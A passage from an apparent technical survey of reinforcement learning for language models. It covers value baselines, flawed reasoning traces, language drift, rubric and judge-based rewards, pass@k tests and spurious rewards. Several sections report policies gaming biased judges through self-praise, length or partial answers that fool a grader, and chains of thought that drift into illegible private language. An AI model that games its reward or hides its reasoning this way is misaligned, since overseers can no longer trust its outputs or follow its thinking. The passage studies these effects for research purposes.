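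The formula also limits how high the score can go. If half of the prompts have a 20% chance of success and the other half 80%, then $S$ is 0.09 and $N$ is 0.16 at the start of the traces, so even perfect values would score only 0.36 there. Near the end of a trace, where the outcome is almost settled, the same score would indicate a poor value model.

In a PPO run on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, Pan and colleagues found low explained variance, large gradients and unstable success during the first 150 steps. Using the average reward instead of the value model's predictions for the first 50 steps sped up learning. They also added noise to a trained value model on another game. Performance fell as the noise increased and collapsed when the noise reached about 20 times the typical value. That is an extreme case, so it doesn't establish how harmful a slightly negative explained variance is.

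The EVPO method uses the value model as the baseline for a prompt when explained variance is positive, and the group mean otherwise. It reached 60.4% on Sokoban, compared with 31.4% for PPO and 15.6% for GRPO. On mathematics, EVPO reached 41.6%, PPO 37.3% and GRPO 37.9%. Each figure is the best score reached during training, measured on only 32 test problems per task. EVPO chooses the baseline using the same rewards it then compares with that baseline, which can slightly bias the update.

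High explained variance does not rule out failure. *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports values above 0.95 late in PPO runs whose reward had already collapsed, while the runs in *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) ended at 0.76 and 0.79 for two model sizes. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that each run's explained variance is computed on rollouts from its own policy and depends on how much their rewards vary. A higher value may simply mean that the outcomes have become easier to predict.

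Explained variance also doesn't detect constant errors. If every prediction is 0.2 too low, the variance of $R-V$ stays the same, but with a lambda of 1 every advantage is 0.2 too high. Developers therefore also need to compare the average prediction with the average reward. They can measure explained variance within groups, as *Li2SAO* does, to find out whether the value model does more than recognise easy prompts.

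### Correct answers with faulty steps

A trace can reach the right answer by a guess or through an error that happens not to matter. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a 32-billion-parameter judge model to look for such traces among three models' answers to mathematics problems. It marked 20% to 40% of the traces with correct answers as flawed. When a 7-billion-parameter model was trained with reinforcement learning, its accuracy rose, but the flawed share stayed near 30%.

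Serious faults appear to be much rarer in frontier models. Yeadon and colleagues used both expert and AI reviews to examine 154 physics solutions with correct answers from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found a false step in 24 (16%). Most of these errors were in side remarks, in calculations that did not affect the requested answer, or in attempts that the model later repaired or abandoned. The main argument failed in only two solutions. In one, the model had to count an equation's solutions below 14 and wrongly treated two of them as equal. Both are below 14, at about 11.79 and 11.85, so the count was still correct.

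The counts depend heavily on what the auditor treats as a flaw. The audit prompt in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) counts skipped steps as flaws, and Ding and colleagues found that many judge models flag trivial issues such as unsimplified fractions. Judges also miss real errors, especially when the final answer is correct. In *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), a judge detected 93.5% of faulty mathematics solutions with wrong answers but 83% of faulty solutions with correct answers. In *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 identified 62.5% of the faulty steps on another set of competition problems.

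Formal tasks avoid this problem because a program can check every step. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) trained a model on logic problems with only an outcome reward and checked 1,768 correct rollouts. It found that 94.6% of the statements followed logically, and that in 89.4% of the rollouts the final answer followed from what the model had already established. Each rollout had about 50 statements, so nearly three were invalid on average.

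Difficulty also affects how often correct answers have invalid traces. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models to imitate flawless solutions to artificial word problems. On problems of familiar length, correct answers almost always came with valid traces. On the hardest problems, which needed more steps than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers had invalid traces. More than half of those traces passed every check of form and arithmetic but used the wrong quantities. Since this training involved no reinforcement learning, outcome rewards cannot be the only cause of such faults. The most extreme count comes from *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), where a judge rejected 181 of 195 traces with correct answers. These traces were selected for the audit, so the count does not show how common the problem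 is.

Training reinforces a faulty method when it succeeds more often than the policy does overall. Suppose the policy solves a problem 40% of the time, a shortcut succeeds 60% of the time, and a proper derivation succeeds 90% of the time. The expected credit is +0.2 for the shortcut and +0.5 for the derivation, so training reinforces both. Once the policy's overall success rate passes 60%, the shortcut's credit turns negative. But if the shortcut always gives the right answer on the training problems, its credit never turns negative, and the reward does not favour the derivation. The policy may then use the shortcut on new problems where the shortcut fails.

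Ding and colleagues observed a similar pattern. When they penalised flawed correct traces as heavily as wrong answers, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose more slowly at first but ended higher. Their method, FAPO, therefore gives a sound correct trace a reward of 1, a flawed correct one 0 and a wrong one −1. In a group with one sound, one flawed and six wrong traces, the mean reward is −0.625, so the flawed trace gets an advantage of +0.625 before division by the standard deviation. With five sound, one flawed and two wrong traces, it gets −0.375. The policy can thus learn from shortcuts while sound traces are rare, and moves away from them later.

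FAPO depends on a judge that can find the flaws. In *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a list of errors that models had made on similar problems. This improved its classification of traces as correct or incorrect by up to 11.6%. However, the list targets errors that lead to wrong answers, so the judge may still miss flaws that look harmless.

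### Reasoning that the answer does not need

Sometimes the reasoning has almost no effect on the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, test this by cutting the chain of thought after each token and measuring the probability that the model then gives its original answer. Let $p_k$ be that probability after $k$ tokens and $p_T$ the probability after the full chain. Their measure is

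$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}D_{\mathrm{JS}}(p_k,p_T)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal. A result near zero means that the model had in effect settled on its answer before it began to reason.

Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 40 kinds of puzzle. The measure fell on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18. It rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Training the model to answer directly worked about as well on tasks where the reasoning had little influence and was too vague for another model to recover the answer.

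A similar test can help detect when a model exploits the checker in mathematics and code, because a model that relies on a loophole may reach its answer early. A model can also reach its answer early without cheating if the problem is easy. Yu and colleagues made the reasoning more influential by first training on a few good traces, or by adding the measure to the reward. Adding it to the reward kept accuracy at the level of ordinary RLVR.

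### Drift into non-standard language

Because an outcome reward does not depend on how the reasoning is worded, the language can change as well. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define drift as the distance between human text and the policy's text:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

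Here $x$ is a prompt, and $P$ gives the probability that a person would write a particular chain of thought and answer. The expected reward depends on the probability of the correct answer $y^*$:

$$\pi(y^*\mid x)=\sum_z\pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y^*\mid x,z)$$

The chain of thought $z$ appears only inside the sum, so a policy could replace ordinary reasoning with a private code and earn the same reward, as long as it still reached the right answers. Sullivan and Koller prove that drift under RLVR therefore has no upper limit, even if the expected reward never falls during training.

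Imitating a fixed collection of texts does limit how far the model's probability for a text, $\pi$, can fall. Training lowers the cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln\pi$ over the collection. If the starting cross-entropy is $C$ and a text has probability $D$ in the data, its $-\ln\pi$ cannot exceed $C/D$, because that text alone would then push the average above its starting level. The proof assumes that every possible text has some probability in the data. For a rare text, $C/D$ is enormous, so the theorem does not guarantee readable language in practice.

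The proof also does not show that RLVR will cause drift. Sullivan and Koller expect drift mainly on tasks that the base model cannot already do, because training must then discover new behaviour instead of strengthening what the model already does. They tested this on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with three small base models. They ran RLVR five times and imitation five times on each model.

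To measure legibility, they cut each trace at ten points and had three other small models predict the final answer without seeing the problem. A prediction counted if it matched the policy's answer, even if that answer was wrong. A negative gap in the table means RLVR traces were harder to follow than traces from imitation at similar accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy before training | After imitation | After RLVR | Legibility gap |
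|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 32% | 23% | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 24% | 12% | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 63% | 79% | +0.01 |

Qwen could already solve most of the problems but often lost credit by writing past its answer. Learning to stop accounted for about two-thirds of its improvement, and its language hardly drifted. Llama and Gemma had to learn much more, and their traces became harder to follow. One Llama trace confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. Llama and Gemma models from different RLVR runs also had more trouble following each other's traces than models from different imitation runs did, so the drift took a different direction in each run.

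These results fit the hypothesis, but Qwen is the only model in the comparison that already knew the task, and it also differs from the others in other ways. The traces were at most 256 tokens long. Vague or incomplete reasoning would also lower the legibility score, even if the words kept their usual meanings.

In a further theorem, Sullivan and Koller state that any fixed limit on drift also limits the achievable reward. Their definition of drift covers the answer as well as the chain of thought, so the theorem doesn't imply that readable reasoning must reduce accuracy. If people give a wrong answer 10% of the time, a policy that almost never does so moves away from human text even if its reasoning is in perfect English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this, but argue that if a human-like trace were followed by the right answer on problems people usually get wrong, the words in the trace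 would no longer have their usual meaning. They did not test the theorem experimentally.

Evidence is mixed on whether a language reward hurts performance. DeepSeek found that rewarding consistent language made R1's reasoning more readable but reduced performance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites an experiment on small models in which an accuracy-only reward reduced language consistency to zero, and adding a language reward restored it without loss of accuracy. Such a reward can keep a trace in one language, but it would not detect ordinary English words used with new meanings, as in the example of the dog.

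## Rewarding answers that no program can check

The policy-gradient update works with any number as the reward, so a developer can replace the checking program with something that judges free text. Such replacements work on far more tasks, but they make mistakes that a program would not, and training can amplify those mistakes.

### Comparing an answer with a reference

Many questions outside mathematics have one short answer that people can word in different ways. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026) gives the example "Is quantum physics deterministic?", with the reference answer "No". Of 16 answers from the policy, two were just "No" and the rest made the same point in longer sentences. All 16 are right, but exact matching rewards only the two short ones, so the group's mean reward is 0.125. The two short answers get an advantage of +0.875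 and the other 14 get −0.125.

A model-based verifier avoids this. It is a language model that reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and returns 1 if the two answers agree. Here it would return 1 every time, so the group would rightly add nothing to the update.

Xiao and colleagues compared several rewards by training two Qwen3 base models on 50,000 university-level questions from subjects other than mathematics. The scores below are averages over four mathematics benchmarks and two broad multiple-choice tests.

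| Reward | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters | Hours of training (smaller model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 46.5 | 49.5 | 45 |
| Handwritten rules | 47.6 | 51.7 | 55 |
| Model-based verifier | 47.7 | 51.8 | 58 |
| Conditional Expectation Reward | 48.7 | 52.3 | 67 |

The verifier clearly beat exact matching but led handwritten rules by only 0.1 points.

### Using the policy's own probabilities

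Conditional Expectation Reward (CER) needs no separate verifier. It measures how likely the policy is to give the reference answer after the kinds of reasoning that lead to the answer it actually gave. For an answer $a$ and a reference $y^*$, the score is

$$\rho(a)=\frac{\sum_j \pi_\theta(a\mid x,z_j)\,\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z_j)}{\sum_j \pi_\theta(a\mid x,z_j)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt and the $z_j$ are the chains of thought in the group. CER needs no extra rollouts, only extra probability calculations.

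Suppose the correct answer is 14 and the group has two chains of thought, one careful and one careless. After the careful chain, the policy answers 14 with probability 0.9 and 13 with probability 0.1. After the careless chain, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. The answer 14 then scores (0.81 + 0.04)/1.1 = 0.77, and 13 scores (0.09 + 0.16)/0.9 = 0.28. In a real training example with the same correct answer, 14 scored 0.752, 13 scored 0.313 and 94 scored 0.00004.

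The formula gives credit to any wrong answer that the policy tends to confuse with the right one, whether or not that answer is partly right. Xiao and colleagues attribute the partial credit for 13 to its closeness to 14, but the formula has no term for numerical distance.

They also prove that the average CER equals the average exact-match reward. In the example, the policy answers 14 in 55% of cases, so the average exact-match reward is 0.55. The average CER is 0.55 × 0.77 + 0.45 × 0.28, which is also 0.55. The two rewards still produce different updates, because training treats each CER score as a fixed number even though it depends on the policy. In this example, the right answer scores about 0.5 more than the wrong one under CER, compared with 1 more under exact match.

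CER beat the verifier by 0.5 to 1 point. With eight chains per score instead of 16, it took about as long as the verifier and beat it by half a point on the smaller model. On mathematics training data, it roughly tied with handwritten rules. A simpler reward, the probability of the reference answer after the policy's own chain of thought, did worse than exact matching on the general questions (44.9 and 48.4).

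### Scoring against a rubric

Medical advice and stories have no single reference answer. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey, describe how developers have borrowed the rubric from education. A rubric splits a judgement of quality into explicit criteria, and a judge model checks each one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula:

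$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0}w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k|w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, negative for faults, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion applies and 0 otherwise.

Suppose someone asks what to do about a headache one day after a blow to the head. The policy writes a short answer and a long one, and the long one includes the false claim that normal pupils rule out bleeding.

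| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists warning signs that need urgent care | 5 | yes | yes |
| Mentions that blood thinners raise the risk | 3 | no | yes |
| Recommends rest | 2 | yes | yes |
| Is clearly organised | 1 | yes | yes |
| Makes a false medical claim | −4 | no | yes |
| **Reward** | | 12/15 = 0.80 | 11/15 = 0.73 |
| **Advantage** | | +0.033 | −0.033 |

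GRPO divides these advantages by the standard deviation, which turns them into +1 and −1. If the judge misses the false claim, the long answer scores 1.0 and the signs swap. This one error reverses the update for every token in both answers and makes the policy more likely to repeat the claim.

In Rubrics as Rewards, a 2025 method, a judge gives each answer a single score based on the whole rubric. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on Qwen3-4B with HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria. Training with one general rubric improved the model's HealthBench score by 8.3%, and training with a separate rubric for each prompt improved it by 13.5%.

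A rubric can only be as precise as the question allows. "Explain machine learning" has so many good answers that its criteria are bound to be vague. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, therefore rewrite the questions as well:

1. Four teacher models answer a broad question, and a model extracts the key points from their answers.
2. A model rewrites the question as a concrete scenario whose answer depends on one or two of those points.
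3. A model compares a teacher's answer with the policy's and turns the differences into criteria, with a weight of 3 for essential content and 1 for optional content.
4. A filter keeps the questions on which the policy passes 20% to 50% of the time.

General rules, such as safety and factual accuracy, make up 30% of the reward, and criteria specific to the question make up 70%. An answer that follows all the general rules and meets one of two essential criteria and both optional ones gets 0.3 + 0.7 × 5/8 = 0.74.

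On the hard prompts of Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares answers in pairs, QUBRIC raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score from 71.0 to 76.5. Rubric training on the original questions lowered the score to 68.6. Training on questions rewritten without key points raised it to only 73.6, partly because the rewritten questions cited documents that the policy could not consult. In one such case, all four sampled answers failed all six criteria, so they provided no training signal. With key points, 10 of 13 criteria distinguished between the answers. QUBRIC also raised the average score on three benchmarks of legal, moral and narrative reasoning by 6.3 points, though only in single runs.

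A program can still check some criteria in a rubric. For questions about images, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use a program to check those criteria and a judge for the rest. If a criterion concerns the time on a clock, a language model extracts the time from the policy's answer without seeing the correct time, and a program compares the two. An answer that fails an essential criterion gets no reward. Under that rule, if avoiding false claims were essential, the long answer about the headache would get 0 and the advantages would be +0.40 and −0.40.

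With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, this method beat RLVR by an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points across 15 benchmarks, depending on the training data. The team also tested the judge on 1,000 deliberately defective answers. On those designed to fool it, the judge gave undeserved credit in 18.0% of checks with the program and 21.2% without it. Its accuracy on ordinary answers was about 95% either way, so average accuracy is a poor measure of how easily a policy could exploit a judge.

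### Learning a reward from preferences

A preference reward model has neither a reference nor a list of criteria. People compare pairs of answers, and a network learns a score $r$ for each answer such that the probability of a person preferring A to B is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If a reward model trained on human preferences scores answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.2, it predicts that a person would choose A 73% of the time. If these two answers form a group, their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5 before division by the standard deviation. The model can score any text, but it learns whatever the raters tended to like, including features such as length.

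Zhang and colleagues used one of these models, Skywork-Reward-V2, as a baseline for QUBRIC. Answers grew longer until they exceeded the benchmark's limits, and the Arena-Hard score on hard prompts fell from 71.0 to 25.8. A length penalty brought it back to 71.4, but the creative writing score still fell from 51.6 to 42.3. The same run slightly improved scores on two other instruction-following benchmarks. This was one reward model in one set-up, so it doesn't show that preference rewards fail in general.

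### Random and systematic errors

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score into the true quality $R^*$, a bias $B$ that depends on the text, and random noise $\varepsilon$. If the noise averages zero for every trace $y$, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R^*+B+\varepsilon)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R^*]+\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[B]$$

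Random errors in a judge's grades average out over many answers, but a consistent bias remains and becomes part of what training maximises. If each grade has a typical random error of 0.3, the average of 900 grades has a random error of about 0.01. If the judge adds 0.1 whenever an answer sounds confident, the average for confident answers stays 0.1 too high, however many grades it includes.

A judge can make frequent mistakes without changing the direction of the update. If it reverses 10% of its verdicts at random, meeting a criterion raises the expected verdict by 0.8 instead of 1. This holds only if the error rate is the same for all answers.

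Noise still harms training, and GRPO can make the harm worse. When eight answers are equally good, a noisy judge gives them slightly different scores. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which turns those differences into advantages of normal size.

Over a long trace, GRPO credits a bias in the reward in the same way as a real improvement. Suppose that 30% of the continuations from some point sound confident and earn the extra 0.1, so that the average bonus is 0.03. GRPO gives the bonus to every token of a confident trace, but over many rollouts it cancels out for tokens that don't affect the tone. An opening that commits the policy to a confident tone keeps a credit of 0.10 − 0.03 = +0.07, and one that commits it to caution gets −0.03. A bias toward length is reinforced in the same way, through many small decisions to add another point.

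A value model can't predict the noise in the reward, but it does learn the bias. Its prediction rises by 0.07 at the confident opening, and with a low lambda the policy receives that credit immediately. More precise credit assignment can therefore make a policy exploit a flawed reward sooner. Explained variance doesn't reveal the problem, because it rises when the value model predicts the bias well.

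To test how biases spread, Wang and colleagues added known biases to a judge while training Qwen3-4B with GRPO. The judge gave a bonus of 0.5 for a feature such as self-praise, certain words or a particular format. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It started sooner when the feature had appeared more often in successful answers than in failed ones during the first 60 steps, as expected from GRPO's shared credit.

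Training on health questions raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 without the added bias, but lowered it to 36.1 when self-praise earned a bonus. Natural biases are usually subtler than a fixed bonus, so these runs are better evidence of how a bias does harm than of how much harm it usually does.

### When judging is easier than writing

A policy can learn from a judge no more capable than itself if recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. Motwani and colleagues call this difference in difficulty the generation-verification gap. They define it as the average quality of the answer a model picks from $N$ of its own attempts, minus the average quality of a single attempt.

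Suppose a model writes a good story 30% of the time and, given one good and one bad story, picks the good one 70% of the time. If it writes two stories and picks one, both are good 9% of the time and exactly one is good 42% of the time, so it ends up with a good story 0.09 + 0.42 × 0.7 = 38% of the time. If it picked at random, the figure would stay at 30% and it could learn nothing from its judgements.

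To test for the gap, Motwani and colleagues had Qwen3 models compare their own stories in pairs, with GPT-5.2 as the outside judge. Stories selected from two or more attempts beat single attempts. The advantage grew with the number of attempts and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion-parameter one.

Their explanation is that writing requires searching through a huge number of possible texts, while judging only requires comparing the ones in front of the model. The argument is weaker when a judge needs the same knowledge as the writer, as with the claim about pupils. A criterion can supply that knowledge. For example, a judge can apply "explains that water expands on freezing because of hydrogen bonds" more easily than "gives an accurate explanation". Zhang and colleagues found that judges agreed more on the more specific criteria, with an average kappa (agreement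 beyond chance) of 0.72 against 0.61, though the study had only 59 examples of the vaguer kind.

Rubric Curriculum RL (RcRL) uses a frozen copy of the starting model to compare all pairs of answers in a group on one criterion. Each answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. In creative writing, training adds a new criterion every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the older ones share the rest.

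In a group of eight answers with three active criteria, an answer that wins six of its seven comparisons on plot, four on character and one on the newest criterion scores 0.25 × 6/7 + 0.25 × 4/7 + 0.5 × 1/7 = 0.43. The group average is always 0.5 if there are no ties, so this answer's advantage is −0.07. A trick still raises an answer's advantage unless all eight answers use it.

The researchers switch to new criteria because, when they trained on a single criterion, performance on it kept improving but overall story quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined.

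The table compares the parts of the method on Qwen3-4B. FictionBench is a test of short stories, with GPT-5.2 as the judge.

| Training | Wins against the starting model, FictionBench | Improvement on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Rubrics as Rewards | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| Pairwise comparisons only | 69.6% | not reported |
| New criteria over time only | 55.7% | 13.4% |
| Full RcRL | 73.9% | 14.6% |

Most of the gain in fiction, where absolute scores mean little, comes from comparing answers, while most of the gain in health comes from the changing criteria. Three professional annotators also preferred RcRL's stories to the starting model's in 70.5% of comparisons. This is stronger evidence than an evaluation by another model, but the annotators did not compare RcRL with Rubrics as Rewards. The method also requires many comparisons. Comparing every pair in a group of eight answers takes 28 comparisons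 per criterion, or 364 for 13 criteria.

### Measured exploitation and its remedies

Mahmoud and colleagues measured exploitation directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science rubrics with a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they had three frontier models check the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit. The table gives the share that all three rejected.

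| Judge during training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Stronger | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The judges accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, implied a point without stating it, or made a related point instead of the required one. Both judges made a similar mix of these errors, but the weaker one made about seven times as many.

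A better judge can't make up for what the rubric leaves out. After medical training with the stronger judge, the three frontier models preferred the trained policy on 86% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% concerned correctness or the absence of faults. The headache rubric would have the same weakness without its last criterion, since even a perfect judge would then give the long answer 1.0 and the short one 0.73.

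In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar divergence with Qwen3-8B. On HealthBench's hard questions, the score from the training judge kept rising, reaching 72%, while the score from a stronger judge peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell. When the two judges disagreed, it was almost always because the training judge gave credit that the stronger judge would have withheld.

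Their remedy leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, using the same selection for all rollouts of a prompt. If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, the average advantage before standardisation only shrinks by the factor $1-f$, and its variance is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where $\delta_k$ is the difference between the answer's verdict on criterion $k$ and the group average. With equal values of $\delta_k$, an advantage from one criterion of weight 5 has five times the variance of the same advantage from five criteria of weight 1. Tricks that satisfy a single criterion therefore get a less reliable reward than broad improvements. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not as a proven explanation.

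Between steps 400 and 600, dropping about half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science. The best scores during training hardly changed. In science, the score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 22 when all criteria were kept, so dropping criteria slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. Dropping similar criteria together helped further, because a near-duplicate could otherwise keep rewarding the same trick. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers lowered the medical score to 27.0, below the 28.2 from ordinary training.

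*RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubrics before training starts, and developers could combine this with dropout. Developers could also stop training early. Mahmoud and colleagues have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less likely those answers become when the rubric is removed. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In all four main runs, it tracked the frontier models' scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and was smallest within 100 steps of the scores' peak. Developers can therefore choose a stopping point without an outside judge, but because the measure depends on the same rubric, it can't reveal faults the rubric doesn't cover.

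## Testing whether training added ability or made existing ability more reliable

A higher score after training can mean that the model solves problems it could not solve before, or that it more often finds answers it already found occasionally. Researchers try to tell these apart by giving the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) many attempts at each problem. If it then solves as many problems as the trained model, training mainly made existing ability more reliable.

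### How pass@k works

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a problem with a success rate of $p$ per attempt, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$. Since $p$ is unknown, testers draw $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate how likely a random selection of $k$ of them is to include a correct one:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

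With one correct answer in four attempts, the estimate for $k=2$ is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

Suppose a test has two problems, A and B, with the following invented success rates.

| Model | A, per attempt | B, per attempt | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30% | 1% | 16% | 51% | 96% |
| Trained | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 50% | 61% |

The trained model does much better with one attempt, but the base model matches it at about eight attempts and does better with more. Training made A reliable but B harder to reach.

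If the base model instead solved B once in a million attempts and the trained model 5% of the time, pass@256 on B would rise from 0.03% to almost 100%. This would count as new ability on the test, although the base model would have a 50% chance of solving B within about 700,000 attempts. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so an ability can only be new in the sense that the base model is unlikely to show it within a practical number of attempts.

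### Base models that overtake trained ones

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after RLVR. For mathematics, it tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when allowed tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. Tests on code and on questions about images showed a similar pattern.

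The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems, and tested it on 821 others. Scores are percentages.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
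| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

By the end of training, the model's score with 256 attempts per problem had fallen by about five percentage points, or about 43 test problems. The drop was small at first. In a separate comparison of six algorithms, models trained with three of them scored slightly above the base model on the test problems.

On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23. It still solved fewer problems than the base model at a sampling temperature high enough to make its answers equally varied, so reduced randomness explains only part of the difference.

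The test can detect added ability. A Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces scored higher than its base model at every $k$, which Yue and colleagues attribute to reasoning patterns learned from DeepSeek-R1.

### Gains from random and wrong rewards

If training mostly brings out what a model can already do, a poor reward might be enough. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the correct reward with worse ones. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

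| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo2 models mostly gained little from the random and wrong rewards, or got worse.

Much of the gain came from writing Python code more often. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B included Python code in 65% of its answers, though it could not run the code. Answers with code were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for those without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points.

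A random reward carries no information about which habit is better, and the average advantage is zero. Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, which limits how far training can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 90% can never reach the upper limit, which would be 108%, but clipping stops downward pushes once its probability falls below 72%. An unlikely token can reach both limits. Random pushes therefore tend to favour whatever the model was already likely to write. Without clipping, accuracy rose or fell by chance from run to run.

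*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews alternatives to this explanation. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest of 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, so it had probably seen many of the problems before. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that the training makes the model retrieve stored answers. Other work finds the clipping effect too small to matter and reports gains in strong models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its own training data did not overlap with Qwen's.

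Memorised test problems cannot explain all of the improvement. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 checkpoint on prompts made of random tokens, with random rewards. With an instruction to solve the mathematics problem and show its reasoning, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Neither the prompts nor the rewards contained any mathematics to learn from, so the model must already have had the ability. Some of the rise may reflect better formatting, since the instruction also specified how to write the answer.

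These results make a gain on an old benchmark weak evidence of learned reasoning, especially for Qwen models. Correct rewards may still teach something, because they had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, which is newer than the models' training data. The other rewards changed accuracy on that test by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. With correct rewards, the share of answers containing code also fell again later in training as the model's reasoning in plain language improved.

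### Random changes and votes

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) replaced reinforcement learning with a random search over model weights. They made 5,000 copies of a model, added small random changes to each copy's weights, and scored every copy on 200 training examples. They then answered each test question by taking a vote among the answers of the best 50 copies. The table gives accuracy in per cent. All three methods used similar training compute.

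| Model and benchmark | Base | PPO | GRPO | Random changes and vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3-7B-Instruct, Countdown | 64.8 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 85.0 |
| OLMo3-7B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 60.6 | 63.1 | 63.5 | 73.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, GSM8K | 79.8 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 87.1 |

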